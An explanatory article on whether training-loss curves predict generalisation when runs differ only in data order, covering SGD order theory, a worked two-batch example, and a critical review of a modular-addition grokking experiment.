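# Whether training loss predicts generalisation when only the order of the training data differs

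## What training loss measures and how data order changes a model

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the network does well on a set of examples. A training program usually works through the examples a few at a time, most often in random order, and changes the weights after every few. The order affects the finished model because each change to the weights depends on where the earlier changes left them. Two runs with the same starting weights and the same examples in a different order can therefore produce models that behave differently on inputs that neither run used. People who train models mostly watch the training loss curve. The question is whether that curve shows which of the two models will do better on those new inputs.

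The *loss* measures how wrong a model's output is on an example, so lower is better. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The *gradient* of the loss gives how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. A *gradient step* moves all the weights a little way against the gradient, and the *learning rate*, η, sets how far. The examples used in one step form a *batch*, and one pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) has a small example in which every step uses all the training points, so an epoch is a single step and order cannot matter. In *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), each step uses only some of the examples. With 1,000 examples in batches of 10, an epoch has 100 steps, each starting from weights that the previous steps have changed.

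*Generalisation* is how well a model does on examples outside its training set. Researchers may measure it on unseen examples of the same kind as the training data, on inputs chosen to differ systematically from that data (*out-of-distribution accuracy*), or on benchmark tasks other than the one the model trained on (*downstream accuracy*). A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another, so a claim that one data order "generalises better" is incomplete without a specified test.

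### Running, full and held-out loss

Training software nearly always plots the *running training loss*, which is the loss on each batch, computed just before the model updates on that batch. A curve with 100 points therefore comes from 100 slightly different models, each scored on a different batch. The *full training loss* is the average loss of one fixed model over the whole training set, and computing it takes an extra pass over the data. *Held-out loss* is the average loss of one fixed model on unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data.

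The running loss and the full loss can differ a good deal even on the same data. In *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, mgilson (2017), a user of the software library Keras, asked why the loss at the end of the last epoch did not match the loss from evaluating the network on its training data. According to the Keras documentation, the logged loss is an average over batches while the model is still changing, so the early batches of the epoch raise it. Keras also switches off some mechanisms at evaluation, such as dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* avoids the mismatch by computing training and test loss with the same weights, those before the update. Its small network ends with a loss of 0.0105 on the training points and 0.0093 on the test points.

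The words "just before" in the definition matter too. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) measured how a single gradient step changes different losses, for several network designs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The full training loss and the test loss changed by nearly the same amount, while the loss on the batch used for the step changed far more. A program that logged each batch's loss after the update would therefore draw a curve that is much too low.

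### When the running loss estimates held-out loss

Running training loss is informative about unseen data in one common setting, a single pass over a large, randomly ordered training set, where every batch is new. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) explains why. The next batch is a random draw from the process that generates the data, and no earlier step has used it. The model's loss on that batch, measured before training on it, is therefore on average its loss on data in general, which is also what held-out loss measures. This holds only if the current weights are independent of the new batch, given the process that generates the data.

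The loss on one batch is a noisy estimate, so people average over recent batches. However, the older losses in that average were computed with earlier, usually worse versions of the model. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) therefore claims only that the average over the last n batches approximates the test loss when n is small enough.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) compared smoothed running loss with validation loss (another name for held-out loss) wherever both were available. The two matched to roughly the sampling error of the validation loss, which had a standard deviation of 0.001 to 0.002. *Predictable Scale* (2025) also treats the smoothed running loss as an unbiased estimate of validation loss, but its best setting had a smoothed training loss of 2.279 and a validation loss of 2.038, a gap far too large for sampling error of that size.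 Perhaps the validation text was easier than the training text. Despite this gap, both losses were lowest at the same learning rate and batch size. That comparison varied only the learning rate and batch size, so it does not establish that the two losses would agree across data orders.

When two runs each make a single pass over the same data in different random orders, the training loss recorded late in each run is a fair guide to held-out loss, provided the difference between the runs exceeds the noise. The average over the whole run is a worse guide because it includes losses from earlier versions of the model.

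The argument fails when training data is repeated, because from the second epoch on, each batch consists of examples that have already shaped the weights. In Aitchison's limiting case, a network is flexible enough to put all its probability on the recorded answer for every training input, so its training loss is zero whatever its held-out loss. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) finds that, in image classification, how well a model generalises after training on repeated data depends largely on how fast the same kind of model learns from fresh data. But this links held-out performance to a separate run on fresh data, and doesn't make the running loss of the run with repeats a reliable measure of held-out performance.

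When training repeats the data, the order of the examples also affects the shape of the loss curve. *Reshuffling* draws a new random order for every epoch, so an example near the end of one epoch can appear again near the start of the next. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024) reports that the running loss under reshuffling drops sharply at the start of each epoch and then climbs slowly until the next. This pattern appears mainly with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by its recent gradients. The paper attributes it to the quick re-exposure to some examples, together with the optimiser's settings, the batch size and the model's capacity. The gap between consecutive appearances of an example ranges from almost zero to almost two epochs under reshuffling, but is always exactly one epoch under a *fixed order*, which repeats the same sequence on every pass. A fixed-order run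 and a reshuffled run can therefore have differently shaped loss curves for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

Sorting causes a different failure, even when no example repeats, because each batch is no longer a random draw from the whole distribution. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on the easy half of the data and 3 on the hard half, so that its held-out loss is 2, and that it barely changes during the pass. Its training loss rises from 1 to 3 if the easy half comes first and falls from 3 to 1 if the hard half does. Judged by the end of the curve, the second run looks much better, although the two models are almost the same. Anyone who pretrains a language model on text sorted by difficulty or quality has this problem. Computing each model's loss over the full training set removes it, since every model is then evaluated on the same examples, but only held-out data removes the effect of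 repetition.

Held-out loss also becomes a biased estimate of a model's performance when it is used to choose that model. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of someone who computes the test loss of a neural network and of a simpler classifier, then keeps the network because its test loss is lower. The same bias arises if a researcher trains with twenty *shuffle seeds* (numbers that determine the random order of the data) and keeps the run with the lowest held-out loss. Part of that run's lead is luck, so an unbiased estimate requires fresh examples.

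### What an order-only comparison must hold fixed

An *order-only comparison* is between training runs that differ only in the order of their examples. The runs share the same examples, the number of times each appears, the starting weights and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps). Changing the random seed can accidentally change more than the order, because one seed may set both the starting weights and the shuffle. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) avoids this by using variants of a 160-million-parameter language model in which either the starting weights or the data order varies while the other stays fixed. The paper studies which kinds of text contribute most and least to training, and cautiously reports that the pattern seemed somewhat more sensitive to order than to starting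 weights. It had to leave out one seed because the released data lacked a record of the order of the examples.

If the runs share a learning-rate schedule in which the rate falls over time, a late example changes the weights less than an early one, so moving an example to the end also weakens its effect. The comparison is still valid, because this is part of how order affects ordinary training. However, a result found with a decaying rate may not carry over to a constant one.

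Permuting examples usually changes which ones share a batch. With four examples in batches of two, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the batches {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while the order 1, 3, 2, 4 gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Each batch's gradient is the average over its members, so the two runs average different groups of examples as well as seeing them in a different order. The strict version of the comparison therefore keeps the contents of each batch fixed and permutes only the sequence of batches. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) do this in their theory in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, and Sweeney (2026) uses the same batches for both orders in experiments in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, instead permutes individual examples and trains on batches of 256, which changes both the sequence and the batch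 membership. That still fits the definition of an order-only comparison, but any effect it finds could come from which examples share a batch as well as from the order of the batches.

Training on half the data first and then on all of it changes how often the model sees each example, as well as the order. With 1,000 examples, one pass over the first 500 followed by one pass over all 1,000 uses the first 500 twice and the rest once. A control run of the same length, one and a half epochs in random order, also uses 500 examples twice, but a different 500. A difference in either loss between the runs may come only from which examples were repeated. Much work on *curricula*, orders that sort examples by a score such as difficulty, changes both order and repetition. According to LeDoux, Wu and colleagues found only marginal benefits from curricula on clean data, and attributed most of those benefits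 to the changing size of the dataset.

### Two steps in either order

The smallest case in which order matters has two batches, A and B, and one gradient step on each. Write θ for the starting weights, and g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two batch losses at θ. A step on A moves the weights to

θ − ηg_A.

The next step needs B's gradient at this new point, and it is not quite g_B. How much it has changed depends on the curvature of B's loss. The Hessian H_B records that curvature: it is a table of how the slope for each weight changes when any weight moves, and multiplying it by a small movement of the weights gives the resulting change in the gradient. With a single weight it is just one number, for how sharply the loss curve bends. The movement here is −ηg_A, so B's gradient at the new point is approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. Subtracting η times that gives the endpoint:

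A then B: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A.

Exchanging the letters gives the other endpoint:

B then A: θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B.

The large middle term is the same in both, and only the small last term depends on the order. The gap between the endpoints is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), called a commutator or Lie bracket. Sweeney proves that the error of this formula shrinks like η³ when the losses are smooth. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) checked the formula numerically on every model in its experiments and found a ratio of measured to predicted gap between 0.99 and 1.00 for η up to 0.01. The same paper warns that the formula holds only for one small step on each side. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) points out that order can still matter when the bracket is zero, because smaller terms that depend on order can remain.

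Suppose a model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0, and is trained with learning rate η = 0.1 on two batches with losses L_A = ½(θ − 1)² and L_B = 1.5(θ + 0.5)². L_A is lowest at θ = 1 and L_B at θ = −0.5. The gradients at the start are −1 for A and 1.5 for B, and the curvatures are 1 and 3. To first order, both orders reach 0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05. For A then B, the second-order term is 0.01 × 3 × (−1) = −0.03, so θ ends at −0.080. For B then A, it is 0.01 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.015, so θ ends at −0.035. The formula is exact here because the losses are quadratic.

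| | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| Running loss at the first step | 0.500 (on A) | 0.375 (on B) |
| Running loss at the second step | 0.540 (on B) | 0.661 (on A) |
| Summed running loss | 1.040 | 1.036 |
| Final weight | −0.080 | −0.035 |
| Final loss on A | 0.583 | 0.536 |
| Final loss on B | 0.265 | 0.324 |
| Summed final loss | 0.848 | 0.860 |

The run trained on B then A has the lower running loss but the higher final loss. Choosing between the runs by their training curves would therefore favour the one that fits the training set worse.

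The disagreement is not a rounding error. To first order in η, the two running losses are equal, because whichever batch goes first, its step changes the other batch's loss by −ηg_A·g_B, where the dot means multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. The running losses differ by a curvature term, ½η²(g_A·H_B g_A − g_B·H_A g_B), which is +0.004 in the example. The final losses differ by the gap between the endpoints, projected onto the slope of the combined loss, which is −0.012. Both expressions are built from the same gradients and Hessians, and they often have the same sign, but they don't have to.

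The final rows for A and B show that each order gives a lower loss than the other on the batch it ends with. If the held-out examples resembled batch A, B then A would be the better order, at 0.536 against 0.583; if they resembled B, A then B would be better. Sweeney turns this into a general rule that doesn't use training curves. The rule predicts which order is better for some target data by taking the gradient of the loss on that data and checking whether the difference between the two endpoints points up or down that slope.

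Sweeney tested the rule by fine-tuning models on two sources in both orders, mostly training only a small part of the weights. For language models trained on examples of instructions and answers, the rule predicted the better order in 98.1% of cases after one step on each source and in 73.1% after twenty. In 1,020 trials on a Llama model, accuracy was 81.5% at twenty steps and 65.3% at fifty, where guessing would give 50%. The two-step analysis therefore keeps some predictive value over dozens of steps but steadily loses it, and a full training run has thousands or millions of steps.

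### The theory of shuffled gradient descent

Smith and colleagues extend the same expansion to a whole epoch of m batches. To first order, the epoch is equivalent to one large step on the full training set, whatever sequence the batches come in. The next term is η² times the sum of H_j g_k over every pair of batches in which k came before j. Swapping two batches replaces H_j g_k with H_k g_j, as in the two-step case.

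Smith and colleagues then average over all possible orders of the same batches. On average, SGD behaves as if it were descending smoothly on a modified loss, which is the full training loss plus (η/4m) times the sum of the squared lengths of the batch gradients. This added term is an *implicit regulariser*, a penalty that arises from the step size and isn't written into the loss. It steers the weights away from places where single batches have large gradients, even if those gradients cancel in the average. Smith and colleagues note that the learning rate with the best test accuracy is often larger than the one with the lowest training loss, and they find that adding the penalty by hand can raise test accuracy at small learning rates.

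The regulariser belongs to the average over all orders, so it is the same for any two sequences of the same batches and can't show which generalises better. The analysis leaves aside how a particular run deviates from that average, although this deviation is also of size η². Smith and colleagues note that the η² deviation disappears when one epoch runs through the batches and the next runs through them in reverse. They also acknowledge that their derivation needs mη to be small, which is "an extreme approximation" when an epoch has many batches.

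*On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (Beneventano, 2023) relaxes part of that assumption by allowing strong curvature. It compares shuffled SGD, which uses every example once per epoch, with SGD with replacement, which draws each batch from the whole set and so may repeat some examples and miss others. In directions where the loss curves sharply, the two behave alike on average. In flat directions, shuffled SGD drifts towards regions where the gradients of different examples vary less. Beneventano states the theorem "in expectation over batch sampling", so it too describes shuffling in general and can't be used to compare one shuffle with another, although LeDoux describes the regulariser as specific to the permutation.

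A separate body of theory compares data orders by how fast SGD approaches the minimum of the full training loss. The newest result, in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, 2026), covers smooth convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and every local minimum is a global one. It shows that the guarantee for reshuffling is never worse than the one for SGD with replacement, for any reasonable learning rate and any number of epochs. That result doesn't cover designed orders. *Permutation-Based SGD* (Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos, 2021) shows that whether a designed order can beat a random one depends on the problem. With a single weight and smooth, strongly convex losses (bowls that curve upwards everywhere), some sequence of orders converges exponentially faster than random ones. In higher dimensions, this speedup is impossible in general. If some of the individual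 losses are not convex, no order makes the error shrink at a faster rate with the number of epochs than random orders do, at least at a constant learning rate.

Quadratic losses fall in between. For these losses, FlipFlop, which reverses the data order on every second epoch, provably speeds up convergence. Rajput and colleagues argue that this happens because later steps dilute the effect of earlier ones, and the reversal spreads the dilution evenly. The same reversal removes the order-dependent deviation in Smith and colleagues' expansion.

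For smooth losses that may be non-convex, a setting closer to neural networks, *GraB* (2022) uses gradients from earlier epochs to build better orders. It arranges the examples so that the running sum of their gradients stays close to the average. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) compares the guarantees. With n examples and K epochs, the bound shrinks like (nK)^(−2/3) for GraB and like n^(−1/3)K^(−2/3) for reshuffling. With a million examples, GraB's bound is 100 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms, but both bounds describe the worst case, so actual training is unlikely to show that difference. In experiments, GraB did converge faster on both training and validation data. *Tighter Lower Bounds for Shuffling SGD* (2023) proves limits that hold for every permutation and shows that an offline version of GraB reaches them.

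For neural networks, data order can affect more than training speed. On a convex problem with one minimum, a good and a bad order eventually lead to the same model. A neural network's loss has many low regions, and LeDoux argues that order can decide which of them a run enters, so that two models with similar training loss encode their inputs differently. The argument rests on the pair terms H_j g_k. LeDoux says that under reshuffling they point in changing directions and largely cancel, though by Smith and colleagues' calculation their average is the regulariser rather than zero, so only the part that depends on the order cancels. Under a fixed order, the same pairs recur in every epoch. If their contributions keep pointing the same way, their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas a sum of random contributions would grow only with the square root of that number. Whether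 they keep pointing the same way as the weights change is an empirical question. LeDoux's evidence comes from modular addition, where two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy and reshuffling to 0.30%.

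## Modular addition learned from four orders of the same examples

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 makes 2, because the count starts again after 12. LeDoux's experiment uses 9,973 instead of 12. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 9,972, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 9,973. A random guess is right 0.01% of the time.

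There are about 99.5 million such pairs. LeDoux drew 300,000 of them at random for training, roughly 0.3%, and used a million others for testing, so there were about 30 training pairs for each possible answer. The network is a two-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models. It stores a list of 256 learned values, called an *embedding*, for each number, combines the embeddings for a and b, and outputs a probability for each of the 9,973 answers. The optimiser was AdamW, a form of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at every step (*weight decay*). Each run stopped after 5,000 epochs or once test accuracy reached 99.5%.

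The four runs had the same starting weights, examples and settings. The stride order sorts the pairs by the remainder of a after division by 99, and then by a itself. Each epoch therefore starts with the pairs in which a is 0, 99, 198, 297 and so on up to the top of the range, followed by those in which a is 1, 100, 199 and so on. The sorting does not use b, so the answers in any one batch are spread over the whole range. The fixed random order repeats one shuffle every epoch, while another run reshuffles the pairs each epoch. The last order sorts the pairs by their answer.

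| Order | Epochs run | Fit to the training set | Final test accuracy | Seeds tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stride 99 | 487 | close | 99.5% | 6 (5 generalised within 700 epochs) |
| Fixed random | 659 | close | 99.5% | 6 (all generalised within 700 epochs) |
| Reshuffled | 5,000 | complete | 0.30% | 1 |
| Sorted by answer | 5,000 | 0.02% accuracy | 0.01% | 1 |

Training accuracy reveals only one of the two failures. It shows that the run sorted by answer learned nothing useful, but it gives no reason to rank the reshuffled run below the other two, since that run got every training pair right.

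Even the reshuffled run's 0.30% probably reflects memorisation rather than the start of generalisation. Since a + b equals b + a, a memorised pair also gives the answer to its mirror image, and the mirror image of a test pair had about a 0.3% chance of being in the training set. A network that had memorised its training pairs and ignored which number came first would score almost exactly 0.30%. This is an inference from the numbers, and LeDoux could check it by separately scoring the test pairs whose mirror images were in the training set.

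The training curve is also a poor guide to generalisation partway through a successful run. The stride run reached 90% training accuracy by about epoch 140, but its test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. Near epoch 160, the gap between the two was about 90 percentage points. At that point the run looked as if it had only memorised its examples, but stopping it would have prevented its later rise to 99.5% test accuracy. The fixed random run had a gap of about 83 points near epoch 220.

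Researchers call this kind of delay *grokking*. A network fits its training set first and generalises much later, often suddenly. Google's PAIR research group demonstrates it with a simpler task, in which a network is given thirty random binary digits and has to predict whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. With 1,200 training sequences, training accuracy rises first, while test accuracy stays near chance for a while and then rises sharply. A network that memorises also uses the other 27 digits, which don't affect the answer but help distinguish the training sequences.

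### Why a stride of 99 produces a frequency of 101

A network can solve modular addition exactly by using waves. Give each number a position on a circle, as on a clock, with the angle wa for the number a, where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus, and the *frequency* k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. If the embeddings store the cosine and sine of each number's angle, the identity

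cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine give the position of the sum. Nothing further is needed for the remainder, because going past a full circle brings the angle back to where it should be. The network can then score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, at the right answer.

One frequency is not enough in practice, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With a modulus of 9,973 and k = 101, an answer that is off by 99 scores 0.9999. Adding up the scores from several frequencies fixes this, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at others. LeDoux cites work by Gromov that gives explicit weights for a network of this kind that reaches 100% accuracy.

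Many sets of frequencies would work, and which one a network learns is normally more or less accidental. *Grokking on modular addition*, the documentation for a set of trained models on the website Hugging Face, describes two runs at modulus 113 with the same settings, seed and data. One ended with four main frequencies and the other with five. The documentation attributes this to tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic, which grew over 40,000 steps.

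In LeDoux's stride runs, by contrast, the strongest frequency was 101 for all six seeds, although each seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of training pairs. A wave with frequency 101 repeats every 9,973/101 ≈ 98.7 numbers, the closest to 99 that any whole-number frequency gives. Each time a goes up by 99, its angle at this frequency turns by one full circle plus about one degree. Consecutive values of a in the stride order therefore have almost the same cosine and sine at frequency 101, whereas at most other frequencies their angles are far apart.

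LeDoux checked this explanation with short runs at two other strides. For strides of 50 and 150, it predicts frequencies of 199 and 66 (9,973 divided by the stride), and both appeared. This result is the paper's best evidence that the order shaped the representation, because no single training example contains information about the stride.

Frequency 101 was already the strongest by epoch 3. Its successive doublings then stood out one after another: 202 at epoch 21, 404 at epoch 39 and 808 at epoch 61. When a doubled frequency exceeds half the modulus, it appears as the modulus minus that frequency, because the two waves are indistinguishable at whole numbers. For example, 6,464 becomes 9,973 − 6,464 = 3,509. By the end, 40 frequencies had more than ten times the power they would have if it were spread evenly, and the 14 strongest all belonged to this series.

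In the fixed random run, frequency 2,205 was the strongest by epoch 7, but 3,234 was the strongest at the end. LeDoux argues that any shuffle of these numbers happens to contain some periodic structure, which the network can learn when the shuffle is repeated. That is plausible, but LeDoux doesn't predict 2,205 from the shuffle in advance, as the stride test does for 101. A run can also settle on a frequency without influence from the order, as the two runs at modulus 113 did.

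LeDoux also concludes that the stride run had no memorisation phase, and that the network had the right representation from the first epochs but with too few frequencies to work on new pairs. The early appearance of frequency 101 is evidence that the representation was there early, but missing frequencies can't explain the gap between training and test accuracy. A circuit that works only through the sum a + b gives the same answer to every pair with the same sum. Each sum had around 30 training pairs, so a circuit too coarse for the test pairs would also have been too coarse for the training pairs. With over 90% training accuracy and under 5% test accuracy, the network must have been treating the pairs it had trained on differently from new ones. Most likely it was memorising and building the Fourier representation at the same time.

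Finding the right frequency doesn't guarantee success either. The one stride seed that failed also had 101 as its strongest frequency, but it stalled at 20–25% test accuracy because it didn't add enough of the later frequencies.

### Spectral entropy

To measure how far a model's weights have concentrated on a few frequencies, LeDoux breaks the embedding table down into waves and calculates P_k, the share of the total power at each frequency k. The *spectral entropy* is

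S = −(Σ P_k log P_k) / log p.

It equals 1 when the power is spread evenly over all frequencies and 0 when a single frequency has all of it. If n frequencies share the power equally, it equals log n / log p, so 40 equally strong frequencies would give 0.40 at this modulus.

The spectral entropy of the embeddings fell from almost 1 to about 0.60 in the stride run and to 0.58 in the fixed random run. A value of 0.60 corresponds to about 250 equally strong frequencies, so a good deal of power remained outside the 40 that stood out. In the reshuffled run, the entropy barely moved in 5,000 epochs. Unlike training accuracy, spectral entropy separates the reshuffled run from the two successful ones. It can be calculated without test data, but using it this way requires knowing that the task has a solution made of waves.

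But low entropy isn't always a good sign. In the run sorted by answer, the entropy of the table that turns the network's internal values into answers fell from 0.62 to 0.09, far below the 0.60 or so in the two successful runs. That run's embedding entropy also fell sharply after about epoch 4,000, as weight decay shrank the embeddings to under a hundredth of their original size. LeDoux plots test accuracy against entropy for the successful runs, finds nearly identical curves, and concludes that generalisation is a direct function of concentration. Two runs are weak evidence for this, and both quantities changed steadily during training, so a much weaker relationship could produce the same plot.

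### A falling loss at chance accuracy

The run sorted by answer started with a loss of 9.22, about what a network gets by giving all 9,973 answers the same probability (ln 9,973 ≈ 9.21). By epoch 5,000 its loss had fallen to 7.36, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over about 1,600 answers that include the correct one, but its accuracy was at chance. LeDoux takes the drop in loss as evidence of internal reorganisation.

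The order of the examples may explain the fall in running loss more simply, although this is an inference that LeDoux didn't test. A batch of 256 examples covers eight or nine consecutive answers, and the next batch covers the eight or nine after those. Each training step raises the probability of the answers in the current batch. If it also raises the probability of nearby answers, the next batch has a lower loss before the network has trained on it. The running loss would then fall because the network's predictions shift along with the sequence, even if the network hasn't learned any addition.

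A network that ignores a and b could reach a running loss of 7.38 if its latest steps led it to spread its probability evenly over the 1,600 answers nearest the current batch. If it were frozen at any moment, its loss on the whole training set would be at least about 9.2, the minimum for any network that ignores its input. Its accuracy would stay near chance throughout. The low entropy of the output table fits this account if the few frequencies left in it are low ones, because neighbouring answers would then get similar scores. Calculating the full training loss at the end of the run would settle the question. A value near 7.36 would support LeDoux, and one of 9.2 or more would mean that the fall in running loss came from the sorting.

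### Splitting the gradient into content and order

LeDoux also tries to measure how much of the training signal comes from the order. At selected epochs, the program saves the model, runs the epoch as planned and averages the gradients of all its batches. It then goes back to the saved weights and runs three more epochs, each with a fresh shuffle. The average gradient of these three estimates the direction that training would take whatever the order. With ĝ for that direction, scaled to length 1, and g for the gradient of the actual epoch, the two parts are

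g_content = (ĝ · g)ĝ and g_order = g − g_content.

The first part lies along the shuffled average, and the second is everything left over, at right angles to the first.

LeDoux reports that the ordering part makes up about 85% of the gradient's norm, or length, but the figure is a share of the squared length. So a gradient of length 1 would have an ordering part of length 0.92 and a content part of length 0.39.

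The share was 83% for the stride order, 84% for the fixed random order, 87% for reshuffling and 89% for sorting by answer. The two orders that failed had the largest shares, so the measure can't identify a good order. LeDoux accepts this and attributes the difference to whether the ordering part keeps pointing in a useful direction from one epoch to the next. In the reshuffled run, the actual epoch is a fourth random shuffle, so the 87% measures how much one shuffled epoch differs from the average of three others.

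With only three shuffles, these shares should come out too high, although LeDoux calls them lower bounds. Suppose that 25% of the squared length of an epoch's gradient is common to all orders and 75% is specific to each order. Averaging three shuffles cuts the specific part to a third, which makes it as large as the common part. The estimated direction is then 45 degrees away from the true common direction, and the projection captures only half of the common part. The method would give an ordering share of 87.5% when the true share is 75%.

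Dropout may inflate the figures further. These runs used 10% dropout, so two epochs in the same order would still have had different gradients. LeDoux's method counts that difference as an effect of order.

LeDoux also reports an average cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.41 between the ordering and content parts of the gradient in the stride, fixed random and reshuffled runs, and takes this to mean that order carries partly independent information. But the two parts are at right angles by construction, so their cosine similarity must be 0. The published values instead match the cosine similarity between the whole gradient and the shuffled average. That adds no information to the ordering share, which is 1 minus the square of this cosine. For the stride run, 1 − 0.41² gives the share of 0.83.

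LeDoux's *path efficiency* does separate the successes from the failures. It is the distance between a model's first and last weights divided by the total length of the path between them. The values were about 0.0049 for the stride run and 0.0037 for the fixed random run, but only 0.0009 for reshuffling and 0.0008 for sorting by answer. But the failed runs lasted about eight to ten times as long. In a random walk, path efficiency falls with the square root of the number of steps, so the extra length alone could lower it by a factor of about three, compared with the reported factor of 5.5 between the stride and reshuffled runs. A fair comparison would measure all four runs at the same epoch.

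### The effect of one batch on the next

For a batch A followed by a batch B, LeDoux also estimates ηH_B g_A, the change that a plain gradient step on A would make to B's gradient, and calls it the entanglement term. Adding B's observed gradient to this term gives what LeDoux calls the content term. In the fixed random run, the two terms had average lengths of 122.6 and 121.2, while the observed gradient had a length of 3.4. The average cosine between the two terms was above 0.999. LeDoux sees the gradient as the small difference between two large, nearly equal vectors, so that a slight change of order can greatly change its direction.

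The high cosine follows from the definition. Adding a vector of length 3.4 to one of length 122.6 turns the longer vector by less than two degrees, whatever their directions. Any sufficiently long vector in place of the entanglement term would therefore have given a cosine above 0.999.

There is also reason to doubt the length of 122.6. To estimate H_B g_A, LeDoux moves the weights a total distance of 0.0001 along g_A and recalculates the gradient of batch B. The published averages imply that this movement changed B's gradient by about 3.6, which is more than the gradient's own length. The movement is less than a ten-millionth of the length of the embedding table alone, which is about 1,400 at the start of training. The loss would need extraordinary curvature for such a small movement to change the gradient so much. Dropout would easily cause a change this large if the two calculations switched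 off different parts of the network, and LeDoux's written procedure has no step to prevent that. The stride and reshuffled runs show a similar pattern, though in the run sorted by answer the estimated change is only about 5% of the gradient. The dropout explanation is an inference, but it should be easy to check in LeDoux's published code.

Also, the formula is for plain SGD, but the networks were trained with AdamW. AdamW's steps were on average 58 to 246 times as long as ηg_A, depending on the order, and pointed in quite different directions. The so-called content term is therefore not the gradient that B would have had without the step on A.

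AdamW also uses *momentum*, which carries part of each step over into the next, so order matters even without curvature. In a simple version that carries over 90%, two steps move the weights by −η(1.9g_A + g_B) if A comes first and by −η(g_A + 1.9g_B) if B does. The difference is proportional to η, whereas the effect of curvature in plain SGD is proportional to η². Sweeney (2026) makes the same point in the title *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*. Much of the difference disappears if training continues, because the later batch's momentum carries into the following steps.

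These problems weaken LeDoux's account of the mechanism. The difference between 99.5% and 0.30% test accuracy doesn't depend on them.

### How far the result reaches

*The Order Is The Message* is a self-funded preprint by a single author, and there appears to be no independent replication yet. LeDoux has published the code, the exact commands and the raw data, so repeating the experiment should be straightforward. The most useful run to repeat would be the reshuffled one, which LeDoux trained with only one seed. LeDoux reasonably argues that its failure agrees with earlier work on grokking, but the size of the contrast still depends on that one run. The learning rate also fell from 0.001 to 0.0000005 over the 5,000 epochs, so the model could change little late in training.

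LeDoux's fixed orders also group the examples into the same batches in every epoch, and LeDoux leaves separating the effects of grouping and sequence to future work. A run that kept the roughly 1,170 batches intact and shuffled only their sequence in each epoch would show which matters. If that run also generalised, the benefit of the fixed random order would come largely from the repeated groups, and LeDoux's theory about consecutive batches would lose much of its support.

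LeDoux compares the 300,000 training pairs with two theoretical results that Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) derived for modular addition. The first is a lower limit, which shows that networks whose internal features barely change during training need at least a constant fraction of all pairs. The second covers networks that do learn features and comes to about 4.6 million pairs at this modulus. That number is sufficient but may not be necessary, and a network may well succeed with fewer pairs. In the abstract, LeDoux describes the training set as "well below established sample complexity lower bounds", but does not claim in the paper itself to have broken a proven limit.

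Order can't be the whole explanation of grokking either. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used addition modulo 97 with all 1,882 training pairs in every step, so there was no order to vary. The delay still occurred, but it went away when the training set was a larger fraction of all pairs. LeDoux acknowledges that grokking occurs under this kind of training and claims only that order is a major cause of the delay under SGD.

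Order also has a much smaller effect in LeDoux's own experiments with more data. At modulus 97, with 2,500 training pairs (26.5% of the total), all three orders in the table below generalised at every level of weight decay. The table gives the number of epochs to finish, averaged over five seeds.

| Order | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.05 | Weight decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | 230 | 390 | 1,375 |
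| Fixed random | 230 | 381 | 1,206 |
| Reshuffled | 253 | 437 | 1,776 |

A fixed random order reduced the number of epochs by 9% at the strongest weight decay and by 32% at the weakest. The designed order was no better than the random one, and at the weakest weight decay it was slower. LeDoux concludes that order matters most when the examples alone give too little guidance. The results fit that idea, but the two experiments also differed in modulus, batch size and network size. Runs at modulus 9,973 with, for example, 1%, 5% and 20% of the pairs would test it properly.

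LeDoux expects part of the result to be specific to this task. Almost any repeated order of these numbers contains waves that are useful for modular addition, but images and text come with no such guarantee. *Learning to Shuffle* (2026) compares reshuffling, a single repeated shuffle, a fixed unshuffled order and its own new scheme on standard problems. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all four gave the same result to six decimal places. On a smaller set of digits, the results were within 3% of each other, while on California housing data the highest value was about 1.5 times the lowest. The new scheme's gains were largest at a constant learning rate.

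## Chess records with the moves before or after the board position

A record of a chess game can list the moves before or after the final board position, and it contains the same facts either way. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trained language models on one order or the other, using games from the chess site Lichess. With enough computation, the position-first order gave the higher loss. But after further training on two other chess tasks, the position-first model matched the moves-first model on one and beat it on the other.

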